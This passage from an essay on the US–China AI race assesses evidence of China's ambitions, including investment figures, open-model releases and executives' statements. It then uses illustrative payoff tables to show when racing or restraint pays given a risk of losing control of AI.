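American companies have benefited from the idea of a race with China. According to The Wire China, they have used it to ask for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they spread the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. That they benefit is a reason to check their claims, but it does not make the claims false.

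These sources are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the study behind the Transformer article. Rendall and colleagues rely on his work, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two of Rendall's co-authors. Their agreement is therefore little stronger as evidence than one careful reading of the public record.

Other evidence suggests greater ambition. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had promised earlier that year to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan in AI investment, and a state fund for the chip industry, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan. Jin and colleagues note that China's five-year plans make technological self-reliance a national priority.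 According to Reuters, China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States.

Most of this evidence is ambiguous. A country would want its own chips whether it was racing to superintelligence or reacting to American export controls. The sums are large, but the leading AI companies, most of them American, are investing hundreds of billions of dollars. Wu's statement is the clearest, though he was speaking for a company that sells AI services, not for the government.

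China's open models are also ambiguous evidence of whether it is racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that releasing advanced models suggests there is no race, since a state seeking dominance would keep its best work secret. But a country that is behind may gain by publishing, because outside developers improve its models and build products on them. Jin and colleagues found that, around major American policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of language-model projects for further work far more than American developers did. President Xi was still calling for open-source development at the World AI Conference in 2026, which is reasonable evidence against a bid for monopoly as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

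Overall, the public evidence suggests that China wants to be a leading AI power but has not organised itself to reach superintelligence first. This evidence cannot rule out a secret project. The Wire China article predates Mythos, the American model that alarmed Beijing in the spring of 2026, and China's leaders may have changed their minds since.

### How the best choice changes

The following tables use illustrative numbers to show why both questions matter. For each state, dominating the other is worth 100, a world in which neither dominates is worth 60, and being dominated is worth 0. If humans lose control of AI, both states get −100.

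In the first case, a lead is decisive and there is no risk of losing control. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 60, China 60 | US 0, China 100 |
| **US races** | US 100, China 0 | US 50, China 50 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, so the United States does better by racing whatever China does. Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China's aims, that would not change this choice.

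In the second case, a lead is still decisive, but the risk of losing control is 30 percent if one state races and 50 percent if both do. A state that races alone gets 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) = 40. The state that holds back gets 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (−100) = −30. If both race, each gets 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | US 60, China 60 | US −30, China 40 |
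| **US races** | US 40, China −30 | US −25, China −25 |

The game is now a Stag Hunt. The United States should hold back if China does and race if China races, though racing then gains it only 5. China's aims are therefore crucial. With these payoffs, the United States should race only if it is more than 80 percent sure that China will.

The size of the risk and the value of a lead also matter. Suppose Fearon is right that a lead brings only a modest advantage, and the leader gets 70 while the other state gets 50. If both race and neither loses control, each gets 60 on average.

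| | If a lead is decisive | If a lead is a modest advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Racing against a state that holds back pays if the risk is below | 20% | 6% |
| Racing against a state that races pays if the joint risk is below | 53% | 34% |

The second row again assumes that one state racing alone creates a 30 percent risk. If a lead is only a modest advantage and a second racer would raise the risk to 35 percent, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races. In Tan's model of AGI deployment, by contrast, the danger is the same whichever state goes first, so it cannot make restraint the better choice in this way.

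These thresholds depend on how bad a loss of control would be. If the harm to each state were 1,000 instead of 100, racing against a state that held back would be worthwhile only if the risk were below 4 percent, even with a decisive lead.

The calculation has so far treated China's choice as fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state is more likely to race if its rival does. Suppose, in the second case, that China has a 40 percent chance of racing if the United States holds back and a 90 percent chance if the United States races. Holding back is worth 24 to the United States, and racing is worth −18.5. But an American official who looked at China only after the United States had begun racing would see a 90 percent chance that China was racing too, and would conclude that the United States had been right to race.
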